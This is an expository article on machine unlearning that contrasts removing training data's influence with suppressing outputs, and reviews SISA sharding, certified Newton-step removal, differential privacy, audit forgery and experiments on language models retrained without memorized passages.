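# Removal and suppression: erasing the influence of training data versus blocking a model's outputs

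## What removal and suppression each mean

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained AI model forget something, such as one person's records or a copyrighted book. The term covers two aims, and a developer can achieve either without achieving the other. Removal changes the model's internal numbers to exactly or nearly what they would have been if certain examples had never been in its training data. Suppression makes the model, or the product built around it, less likely to produce certain content, whether or not the model's internal numbers still encode that content.

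### Training data, parameters and outputs

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The examples used to set those values are the training data, which for a language model are mostly text. During training, a program runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It repeats this with a great many batches. After training, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a user's prompt, and the output is drawn according to those probabilities. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the output y to the prompt x.

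An administrator can delete a row from a database without changing the other rows, because each row is stored in a known place. Removing a training example from some older kinds of model is nearly as easy. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, give the example of naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters. It consists of counts, such as how many training messages were spam and how many of those contained a given word. To remove a message, the operator subtracts it from each count that included it, and the result is identical to a filter trained without the message. A model trained by repeated small shifts to its parameters has no such counts to correct. Each shift depends on the earlier ones, so removing one example may change every later shift. The example's effect is spread over parameters that also carry the effects of all the other examples,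 so nobody can isolate it.

Before training, a developer can search the dataset and delete examples from it, much as they could with a database. The simplest form of removal from a large model is therefore usually to delete the examples from the dataset and train a new model on the rest.

### How the word came to cover outputs

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning". They wanted systems that could forget a piece of data together with its "lineage", meaning everything the system had computed from it. Their motives included privacy and security. An attacker can corrupt a malware detector by planting false examples in its training data, and the detector stays corrupted until the effects of those examples are removed. They were also motivated by the experience of a member of their laboratory, who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and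 the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search record.

There was already legal pressure in the same direction. Cao and Yang report that by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court. Removing a link from search results leaves the page itself online, so this founding example looks more like suppression than removal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, then gave individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Many machine-learning researchers think that right extends to models trained on the data, but this reading is still disputed. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post accompanying one of the field's main papers, raises the question of what an organization should do with its models when users ask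 it to delete their data.

At that stage the question was only about removal. Most of the models were classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of answers. Forgetting an example might change an answer from "cat" to "dog", but it could not change which answers were possible. Models that generate text and images have no fixed list, and people began to want to prevent particular outputs, such as a private address or a recognisable Spiderman. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace how the term expanded to include this second goal. In early December 2024 they found 810 papers on unlearning or model forgetting on one preprint server. Of these, 428 dated from that year, and only 106 mentioned the European regulation or the right to be forgotten in the abstract. Some of the newer work defines unlearning without referring to the parameters. *When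 Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2024) defines "behavioral" unlearning by a model's visible outputs, on the ground that the parameters of a language model are too hard to interpret.

### Removal, defined against a retrained model

The formal definition of removal needs a few symbols. Let D be the full training dataset and S the forget set, the examples whose influence is to go. What is left, D \ S, is the retain set. Write A for the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model and A(D \ S) is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. A removal method U takes the original model and the forget set and returns a treated model, U(A(D), S, D), or U for short. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate the standard condition. For every dataset D, every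 forget set S and every set R of possible parameter values,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

The condition uses probabilities because training is partly random. The starting values and the order of the examples differ from run to run, so two runs on the same data give different models, and no single retrained model is the correct one to match. The condition therefore compares the spread of models that the treatment might produce with the spread that retraining might produce.

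ε limits how far the two spreads may differ in proportion. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and retraining lands in some region R 1% of the time, the treated model must land there between about 0.90% and 1.11% of the time. An observer who finds the model in R therefore learns almost nothing about whether it was treated or retrained. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes δ as an upper limit on the probability that the proportional bound fails. When ε and δ are both zero, the two spreads are identical. Retraining from scratch achieves this trivially but requires a full training run. For some kinds of model, there are exact and approximate deletion methods that need less computation.

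Treated parameters can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy model in which each training example has its own weight, which is exactly zero unless the example was in the data. If a treatment only shrinks one weight to 0.001, the parameters are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight can tell that the example was there. The (ε, δ) condition rules out this treatment. Let R be the set of all parameter settings in which that weight is not zero. The treated model is always in R and the retrained model never is, so no value of ε can account for the difference.

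Removal can succeed even if the treated model still answers questions about the forget set correctly. It requires only that the model match the retrained reference, which may also answer them correctly by learning from other examples or generalizing. Removal therefore has to eliminate only the *extra* competence that came from training on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a score Feldman devised in 2020, which is the probability that a model gives an example's recorded answer when the example was in training, minus the probability when it was left out. An ordinary picture of a cat scores low because the other cats in the data are enough for a model to get it right. A cat mislabelled "chair" scores high because no model would give that answer without having trained on it. Cao and Yang had also used the retrained system as the standard in 2015, so a mistake that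 both systems make does not count against the treatment.

Researchers measure the match in different ways. The condition above compares parameters, while Ren and colleagues compare distributions of outputs and accept methods that achieve the match by adding text to the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also allow comparisons of behaviour, provided that the standard is always the retrained model, but they class methods that work only on the prompt as external filters. Comparing behaviour is practical because each sample of the retrained reference requires a full training run and nobody can inspect all possible parameter values. However, it gives only indirect evidence about removal, since two systems can give the same answers on the prompts tested and still differ considerably in what they store internally.

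### Suppression, defined by prompts and outputs

No formula for suppression has the same standing. In Ren and colleagues' notation one could write it like this. Let T be the set of outputs that contain the unwanted content, X the range of prompts that the claim covers, and τ a small limit. Suppression holds if

$$P_{\text{system}}(y \in T \mid x) \le \tau \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in } X.$$

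Neither a forget set nor a retrained reference appears in it. The content need not even have been in the training data.

The difficulty lies in choosing T, X and τ. Yoon and colleagues show how hard it can be to define T by asking whether a model that is supposed to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still output that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The range X matters as much, because testing a claim only on polite English questions doesn't show whether it holds for translations or deliberate tricks. A limit τ of one in 100,000 still permits about ten disclosures in a million requests, which may be tolerable for a cartoon character but not for a home address.

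A developer can suppress outputs in the model itself or in the system around it. Further training can teach the model to refuse, or make the unwanted text less likely. In the surrounding system, the developer can filter prompts, check generated text before the user sees it, or add standing instructions to every conversation. When someone copies or publishes the model's parameters, the changes made by training are included, but the filters, which run on the developer's servers, are not.

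Changing a model's parameters is not enough to make a method a removal method, and researchers disagree about how to classify some methods that do this. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the forget set so that its texts become less probable. Ren and colleagues call it "removal-intended" because they sort methods by what their designers were trying to achieve. Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression of output likelihood because nothing guarantees that the result resembles a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues' classification is more useful to anyone who has to rely on the outcome. Ren and colleagues partly support it themselves, since they review findings that many removal-intended methods behave like suppression in practice.

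### One phone number, four outcomes

Suppose a page in a language model's training data contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", which comes from Bogen and colleagues. The forget set S is that page, T is every output that gives Susan's number, and X is every prompt that asks for the number or supplies the start of the sentence. The outcomes below follow from the two definitions.

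**Neither removal nor suppression** happens if the company responds to Susan's complaint by deleting the page from its stored dataset but leaves the model running. Deleting the page would be enough for a database, but the model's parameters are unchanged, so it still completes the sentence with the right digits.

**Removal only.** The company retrains from scratch without the page, which is removal by definition. Whether the model still outputs Susan's number depends on the rest of the data. If her colleagues' numbers, ending in 4565, 4566 and 4568, remain on other pages, the new model may well infer hers. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can produce a deleted number from what it has learned about other phone numbers and numbers in general. Their example uses the digits 1 to 7 in order, so a model might produce it without having seen it in training. This is not a defect in the removal,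 because the model retrained without the page is the reference for what removal should produce.

**Suppression only.** The company keeps the old model and adds an output filter that blocks the ten digits. Ordinary questions no longer bring up the number, but the parameters still encode it. A user who asks for the digits as words may get past the filter, and anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter. The company must also keep Susan's number on a list to block it. Training the model to refuse questions about Susan has much the same result. This changes the parameters, but it teaches the model to refuse, whereas a model retrained without the page would more likely guess wrongly or give no number.

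To combine removal and suppression, the company retrains the model without the page, measures how often the new model gives the number, and adds a filter if the rate is above τ. For an arbitrary number that related data doesn't reveal, retraining alone may be enough. If the model knows only the first six digits, it will guess the last four correctly about once in 10,000 tries, which is within a limit of one in 1,000 but not one in 100,000. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal can make such outputs less likely, but argue that no one can count on this in general. Even when retraining is enough to meet the limit, a user who pastes Susan's contact card into the prompt can get the model to repeat the number unless a filter catches it.

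### The two claims

Bogen, Cooper and their colleagues, whose paper extends work published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, argue that suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data, and that removing the data does not guarantee that the outputs are suppressed. The phone number illustrates both claims. The researchers argue more broadly that people who treat the two aims as interchangeable will expect things of unlearning that it cannot deliver, especially in law and policy.

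Both claims are safe as statements of logic, since one counterexample would establish each. The argument in their paper is mostly conceptual, and its main concrete case is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produced a recognisable Mickey. But the data did include personal photographs in which the character appears, so the case shows how hard it is to draw the boundary of a forget set more than it shows that a model can produce Mickey without training on images of him.

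Experiments are needed to measure how much removal and suppression differ in practice. The claim that suppressing a text does not remove its influence would lose most of its force if models modified to withhold the text were regularly indistinguishable from models retrained without it. The claim that removing a text does not guarantee its suppression would lose its force if retrained models regularly stopped producing what their developers had deleted from the training data.

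## Deleting one person's records from a trained model

Researchers designed removal for cases like this one. A hospital group trains a classifier on 1,000,000 patient records, one per patient, to predict which patients will need to come back within a month. One patient then withdraws her record, as data-protection law may entitle her to do. The forget set is clearly defined because it is that single record. The group needs a model that matches the retrained reference, and the methods for producing one differ mainly in how much computation they take and which kinds of model they work for.

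### Retraining from scratch

The group can delete the row and train a new model, from new random starting values, on the other 999,999 records. This satisfies the removal condition with ε and δ both zero for any type of model. It is also easy to explain to the patient, since the new model never processed her record. But each retraining takes about as much computation as the original training, so if 20 patients withdraw during a year and the group retrains after each one, it has to do 20 full training runs. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could collect requests and retrain periodically, which takes fewer runs but leaves a patient's record influencing the model in use until the next one.

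One shortcut is to log how much each batch of records changed the parameters, then subtract the changes made by every batch that contained the patient's record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, Amnesiac Machine Learning. It is fast but incomplete, because subtraction does not undo her record's effect on the changes made by later batches.

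### Splitting the data before training

A developer who expects deletion requests can arrange the training so that each record only ever touches a small part of the model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known scheme, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The hospital group would apply it like this:

1. Shuffle the records and split them into 20 shards of 50,000, with each record in one shard only.
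2. Train 20 separate models, one per shard, without passing any information between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data gradually. With 50 slices of 1,000 records, train on the first slice and save the parameters, then continue on the first two slices and save again, and so on until the model has trained on all 50.
4. To classify a new patient, run all 20 models and take a majority vote.

Suppose the patient's record is in slice 30 of shard 7. The group loads the parameters it saved after slice 29, before her record had any influence, then retrains from there without her record and replaces the later saved copies. The other 19 models stay as they are, and so does the vote, because it is a fixed rule. A combining program that had learned from her record would need retraining too.

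This is exact removal, but the reference is a set of 20 models trained without her record, since that is what the group's training procedure produces. One deletion requires retraining on at most 50,000 records, a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves only a limited amount of this work, because the later stages of training use the most data and the group must repeat the final stage whichever slice held the record. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that with R slices, an average deletion still requires a fraction 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training, so slicing cannot make an average deletion more than 1.5 times faster, however many slices are used.

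The saving from sharding shrinks as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 0.95, so 20 deletions all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore 20(1 − 0.95²⁰), about 13. For N records, S shards and a batch of K deletions, Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of records to retrain on as

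$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K.$$

| Deletions handled together | Shards affected, on average | Records to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49,999 |
| 5 | 4.5 | about 226,000 |
| 20 | 12.8 | about 641,000 |
| 60 | 19.1 | about 954,000 |

Handling the 20 deletions one at a time would mean retraining on about 1,000,000 records in total, as many as in one full retraining, but it would remove each patient's record promptly. With 60 deletions in a batch, the advantage almost disappears, which is consistent with the researchers' finding that SISA helps only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard. They argue that this is enough in practice, citing evidence that real requests affect around one in a million records.

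Lost accuracy is the larger obstacle. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast. The share of images for which the right answer was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, probably because 20 shards leave each model only about 64 photographs per category. Starting from a model already trained on public images reduced this drop considerably, but SISA then removes only records from the later, sharded training.

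A developer can also put the records most likely to be withdrawn into a few small shards, so that most requests affect the same models. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's exact guarantee covers only requests that do not depend on the published models, so it does not cover patients who withdraw because of what a model predicted about them. The paper obtains a guarantee for such requests by drawing each shard independently.

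### Correcting the parameters directly

For some simple models the group can calculate approximately where retraining would have ended and move the parameters there. Guo and colleagues developed this method for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which give each feature of a record a weight and add up the results. Training looks for the weights **w** that minimize

$$L(\mathbf{w})=\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\mathbf{w}),$$

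where n is the number of records, ℓᵢ(**w**) measures the error on record i, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. This function is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, and it has a single lowest point **w**\*. Taking out the patient's record changes the bowl slightly, so the lowest point moves.

At the old lowest point, the slopes contributed by all the records cancel out. Let Δ be the slope that the patient's record contributed, including its share of the penalty. Without her record, a slope of −Δ remains. Newton's method estimates how far away the new lowest point is by dividing the slope by the curvature:

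$$\mathbf{w}^{-}=\mathbf{w}^{*}+H^{-1}\Delta.$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the bowl curves for the remaining records. If the bowl is exactly quadratic, as in least-squares regression, this single step reaches the retrained solution. In logistic regression the curvature varies from place to place, so the step misses slightly and leaves a small slope. Guo and colleagues prove that this slope is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), which is about 0.01 with a million records and λ = 0.01.

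Even a tiny leftover slope could reveal that the patient's record was used, because its direction depends on that record. The group must therefore add noise during the original training, by including a random term **b**ᵀ**w** that tilts the bowl. Someone inspecting the corrected model then cannot reliably tell the leftover slope from the random tilt. If the leftover slope is at most ε′ and the noise has standard deviation cε′/ε, the result satisfies the (ε, δ) condition with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so a leftover slope of 0.01 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.044.

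That amount of noise covers one deletion. The limits on the leftover error add up over successive deletions, and the group must retrain once the total reaches the maximum the noise can mask. Handling requests together saves work under SISA, but it is a disadvantage here because the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of records removed in a single step. When records are removed one by one, the error grows only in proportion to their number.

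Removing a record can be much faster than retraining. Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features extracted by a separate model. By accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, they could make more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. In a test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections to the model and removing typical ones the smallest, as one would expect from Feldman's memorization score.

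The guarantee requires a convex loss function, a penalty on large weights, training that reaches the exact minimum, and limits on the size of each record and on how quickly the curvature changes. Neural networks fail the first requirement. Their loss surfaces have many low points, and the one training reaches depends on the path taken. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting only a final linear layer on top of a network trained on public data, which helps only if the patient's record was not used to train that network. Later work has improved the approximation for larger convex models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies logistic regression in which the number of parameters p grows with the number of records. The distance from the retrained parameters shrinks in proportion to p^(−0.5) after one Newton step and p^(−1.5) after two. Going from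 100 to 10,000 parameters would therefore cut the error tenfold with one step and a thousandfold with two.

### Limiting every record's influence in advance

The group could also use a differentially private training procedure, which limits how much any single record can influence the model. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the probabilities that the trained parameters fall in any given region differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each record can move the parameters and adding random noise.

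The datasets with and without the patient's record differ only in that record. Guo and colleagues point out that the original model therefore already satisfies the removal condition for her, so the group can leave the parameters alone. It still has to delete the stored row so that later training runs do not use it. The deletion takes almost no extra work because the group already gave up some accuracy when it added the noise.

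The guarantee weakens as more patients leave. Each time a record is removed, the probability can change by a factor of up to e^ε, so the limit for k removals is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, a single deletion allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of 1.11. Twenty deletions allow a factor of 7.4, and a hundred allow more than 22,000, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. The true difference may be much smaller, but relying on that requires a separate argument.

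A developer who expects ten deletions can train with a tenth of its target total ε, which requires more noise. Guo and colleagues tried this with a network that reads house numbers. At a total ε of about 0.1, the network was right 22.7% of the time with differential privacy on every layer. Accuracy reached 71.2% when they used differential privacy only for the earlier layers and Newton corrections for the last one.

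Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of deletion. They require a withdrawn record to have no influence, which differential privacy could guarantee only with ε set to zero, and that would prevent the model from learning anything. The (ε, δ) condition allows a small remaining influence, so the disagreement is about whether approximate removal is good enough for the person who asked.

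### What an auditor can check

The patient, or a regulator acting for her, may want proof that the group did what it claims. Comparing the old and new parameters does not prove this, because a group that trained with differential privacy may legitimately return the same parameters, and a dishonest group could change a few at random.

Thudi and colleagues found a deeper difficulty: training on different datasets can produce the same parameters, to within a computer's numerical error. Each training step computes a change to the parameters for every record in a batch, then applies the average. Many different batches have nearly the same average, just as many different groups of 1,000 people have nearly the same average height. If a batch included the patient's record, there may well be another batch without it that would have changed the parameters almost identically. The researchers prove that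 this becomes more likely as batches get larger.

They tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps whose batches contained a chosen image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one that came closest to reproducing the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the parameters from the original and replacement steps was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they could draw replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

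This defeats a natural form of audit, in which the regulator asks for a log of the retraining that shows the parameters after each step and the batch used to reach them. The regulator recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is close enough, since different hardware gives slightly different results. The group could keep its old model, take the log of the *original* training, and replace only the batches that contained the patient's record. If training went through the data ten times, the group would have to forge ten entries. Every step would pass, and the log would not contain her record even though the model had learned from it.

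It is less clear how often such a forgery would work. The proof shows that suitable datasets exist for any tolerance above zero, but in their experiments Thudi and colleagues forged only individual steps of one small network. They acknowledge that a stricter check might catch their attack. Forging also takes computation, because the group must try each candidate batch. The 60,000 images of digits make only 60 batches of 1,000, so a forger who tried more than 60 candidates per step would do more work than honest retraining requires. With the hospital's million records, the threshold is 1,000 candidates, so forging becomes more attractive as datasets grow.

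Thudi and colleagues conclude that removal should not be defined by a model's parameters. Their argument is convincing against any definition that only requires the treated parameters to be close to ones that training without the record could have produced, since the original parameters may already meet that requirement. It is weaker against the (ε, δ) condition, which compares the results of two procedures over many random runs. Forging a log requires hand-picking batches, which a training procedure that draws them at random does not allow. But someone still has to verify that the developer ran the procedure it described, and this cannot be done from the finished parameters.

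An audit therefore has to cover the training itself. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would let a developer prove that a program ran as stated on the stated data. More simply, the regulator could choose the random seed that determines the batches, so that the group could not select convenient ones. Tests on the finished model can still catch failures. Membership inference, for example, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. A positive result can expose a failed removal, but a negative one does not prove that removal took place. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical criterion that an auditor can test on outputs, instead of comparing the model with a retrained one. It proves that meeting this criterion while preserving the model's usefulness implies approximate removal.

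### Exact deletion in large language models

These methods fit existing language models poorly. Sharding and slicing have to be in place before training begins, so they cannot help with a model already trained in one piece. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider them rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialized training systems and far more storage. The ImageNet results also suggest that 20 models trained on a twentieth of the text each would be much weaker than one trained on all of it. The Newton correction needs a convex function and a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which would mean 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Facts about one person may appear on hundreds of web pages. If each page counts as a record, deleting that person uses up differential privacy's kε bound hundreds of times faster than deleting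 a single hospital record.

Some recent work achieves exact deletion in language models, within narrow limits. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that logs the records, random seed and learning rate for every batch and saves the model at intervals. To delete records, it returns to the last copy saved before they were first used and repeats the training from there, replacing each deleted record with a blank sequence of zero weight. X tested this on Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, by deleting a random 5% of 20,256 text sequences. All 2,775,208,960 values in the resulting model matched those from a separate run that followed the same rules. The two runs shared much of their code, so the comparison could have missed a bug common to both.

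The deletion took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. Such a small saving is nearly inevitable when the deleted records are scattered randomly, because one of them is likely to come early in the run. X calculates that deleting one random record means repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 means repeating 95%. The experiments covered only additional training of models that others had already trained and released, so the method could not remove anything those models had learned earlier.

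In another test, X removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors from the additional training of Llama 3.2 1B. The model's scores on the deleted questions barely changed. This looks like removal without suppression, but X did not measure the model's scores before the additional training, so the model may have barely learned those answers in the first place.

X also describes three systems that reduce the computation needed for exact deletion by confining the data to small, separable parts. S3T, by Chowdhury and colleagues, isolates the data in a sequence of small trainable components. LMEraser, by Xu and colleagues, divides private data among separately tuned prompts. Muresanu and colleagues replace the usual additional training with examples supplied in the prompt. A developer can delete a record by rebuilding or discarding one small part. These designs protect only people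 whose data arrives after the main model is finished.

Even exact retraining can expose the deleted data if the old model remains available. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used the old version of a language model to guide the text generated by the retrained one, and the differences between the two revealed patterns in the deleted data. They demonstrated the attack on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. A developer can withdraw an old model that runs only on its own servers, but cannot recall downloaded copies if it has published the parameters.

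## A language model retrained without texts it had memorized

Retraining a model from scratch without some of its data removes that data's influence by definition, so it is the cleanest test of whether removal also suppresses outputs. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected passages that a model could recite, deleted them from its training data, trained a new model on the rest and tested it on the same passages. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word when they had deleted only exact copies, and about 1% when they had also deleted text that partly matched a passage.

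### Finding the passages and deleting them

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with passages of 50 tokens, or two to three lines of print. Their models used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and came in four sizes, from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters. The training data for all four sizes started from the same 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. These models are small enough to retrain repeatedly. One run at 1.6 billion parameters takes about eight days on a single Nvidia H100 processor, or one day on eight of them.

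For each size, the researchers followed the same steps:

1. Train a model on the full data.
2. Prompt it with the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. If the next 25 tokens match the document exactly, record all 50 as a memorized passage.
3. Delete the memorized passages from the training data, along with anything else that matches them under a chosen rule.
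4. Train a new model of the same size from scratch on the remaining text, and repeat the test on the recorded passages.

The rule in step 3 depends on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If each word is one token, the sentence "the cat sat on the mat by the door" contains the 5-gram "cat sat on the mat". A web page that reads "my cat sat on the mat yesterday" shares that 5-gram but no 6-gram with the sentence. A rule that deletes any text sharing a 5-gram would therefore delete the page, while a rule based on 6-grams would keep it. The smaller n is, the more text the rule deletes.

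Liu and colleagues call a passage an "n-gram member" of a dataset if the two share at least one n-gram. Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared 50-character strings when it evaluated GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared 8-token runs for Llama 3. To filter the training data, Liu and colleagues slid a 50-token window along it and deleted the window's contents whenever the window shared an n-gram with any memorized passage. With n = 50, this deletes only exact copies. They also tried n = 20, 10 and 5.

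### What the retrained models could still complete

The table gives the share of memorized passages that the retrained model completed exactly.

| Model size (parameters) | Memorized passages | n = 50 (exact copies) | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 billion | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
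| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| *Training text deleted (approx.)* | | *0.05%* | *0.6%* | *1.6%* | *31%* |

The strength of the filter matters far more than the size of the model. Larger models completed a similar or slightly smaller share of the passages, but they had memorized more to begin with, so the number they could still complete rose with size. After the n = 5 filter, that number was about 1,300 for the smallest model and about 1,700 for the largest.

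Exact completion is a strict test that excludes near misses, which would also matter to someone worried about a leaked document. At 1.6 billion parameters, allowing up to five tokens to differ raises the share of passages that survive exact deletion from 40% to 54%, and allowing ten raises it to 61%. With the same allowances, the shares after the n = 5 filter are 1.4% and 2.2%. The test also used one prompt per passage and only the most probable continuation. The model might still produce some of the passages that failed if given a longer prompt, or with the random sampling that most products use.

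*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that research on extracting training data more often uses a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. Liu and colleagues also tried that length, with 88,803 passages that the 1.6-billion-parameter model had memorized. The retrained model completed 43% of them after exact deletion, 14% after the n = 50 filter (which at this length matches only part of a passage), 2.2% with n = 20 and 0.8% with n = 10. Doubling the length changed the result for exact deletion little.

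Which passages survive depends partly on chance. The researchers retrained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the data with exact copies deleted. The share of passages it completed stayed between 39.6% and 43.6%, but the passages varied, and only 22.5% of the original list was completed in all five runs. If a developer retrains a model once and finds that a particular passage is gone, another retraining on the same data could bring it back.

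Because of the same randomness, deletion probably accounts for only part of the 60% drop. Liu and colleagues selected passages that one particular model had completed. A second model trained on the full data would presumably have failed to complete some of them too, but the researchers did not train one for comparison.

### Why the passages survived

To find out where the completions came from, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for near-duplicates of six surviving passages, two each from the n = 50, 20 and 10 filters, and found them for all six. The search was too resource-intensive to run on more passages. They also printed random samples of the surviving completions at each filter strength, which show three overlapping causes.

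Near-duplicates explain much of what survived exact deletion. One deleted passage introduces and then quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Another page in the data quotes the same amendment with an ellipsis and with "wherein" split into two words. A third page introduces it differently and leaves out a comma. Neither page contains an exact copy of the 50 tokens, so the filter left both in the data, and the retrained model could learn the wording from them. Many other passages that survived are templates that a website repeats with one detail changed, such as pages about family names that differ only in the surname.

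The retrained model still produced some texts removed by the n = 20 filter because shorter fragments of them remained in the training data. For example, one website introduces every topic with the same stock sentences, which include "a selection of articles related to" the topic and a reference to a table of contents. The name of the topic interrupts the stock wording every few words, so two pages on different topics share several short runs of tokens but none as long as 20. The filter therefore removed the page on Tamil script but left the pages on other topics. The retrained model learned the template from those pages and filled the gaps by copying "Tamil Script" from the prompt. It also still produced part of the constitutional clause that makes federal law supreme, presumably because other pages quote the clause in pieces or with small changes.

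Most of the text that survived the n = 5 filter follows a pattern. Given the start of the ten times table, the retrained model continued from 10 × 3 = 30 to 10 × 7 = 70. Other texts in the sample list the alphabet, the days of a week in December or the abbreviations of the US states. One is a numbered list of presidents. The prompt covers George Washington and most of the entry for John Adams, and the model added Thomas Jefferson and James Madison with the right years in office. Completing that list requires facts about the presidents as well as counting. The model could have learned those facts from pages where they are worded differently.

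Liu and colleagues used three rough indicators of how predictable the survivors were, but did not count how many survivors each cause explains. They checked whether the original GPT-2 XL, trained on different data, gave the same completion, and whether a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu did. They also asked another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether each completion merely continued a pattern. All three indicators rose as the filter became stronger. None is conclusive. A famous quotation may appear in any large collection of web text, so two models can agree on it because both memorized it.

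The 40% figure also depends on how the researchers chose passages. They tested only the opening tokens of each document, and web pages often open with titles, menus and standard introductions. The figure might be quite different for paragraphs from the middle of essays or novels.

### A second test on a newer model

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion version on OLMo-2-1B, a fully open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, about six times as many as Liu and colleagues used. To save computation, they ran this and nine other experiments within a single training run.

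They took a copy of the original model saved after 90,000 of 100,000 training steps and used the same test to find passages that it could continue for 25 tokens when given the preceding 25. They picked 1,000 of these passages and replaced every piece of training data containing any of them with other text from the same source. Then they trained again from the same starting parameters. Apart from the changes made for the ten experiments, the new model trained on the same batches in the same order as the original.

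The new model completed 74.4% of the 1,000 passages, although the paper's supplement says only "above 60%". Many of the memorized passages were software licences and other standard text. For example, the notice that opens the Apache License appears in many files with different years and names, so deleting one exact version leaves the others. These near-copies may explain why the share was so much higher than in the earlier experiment, since a larger dataset has room for more of them.

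Unlike Liu and colleagues, Bordt and Pawelczyk had a comparison model that did train on the passages. Its completion rate varied during training and was highest in the saved copy they had used to choose the passages, as expected from a selection effect. This confirms that a model can lose the ability to complete some passages without anyone deleting them.

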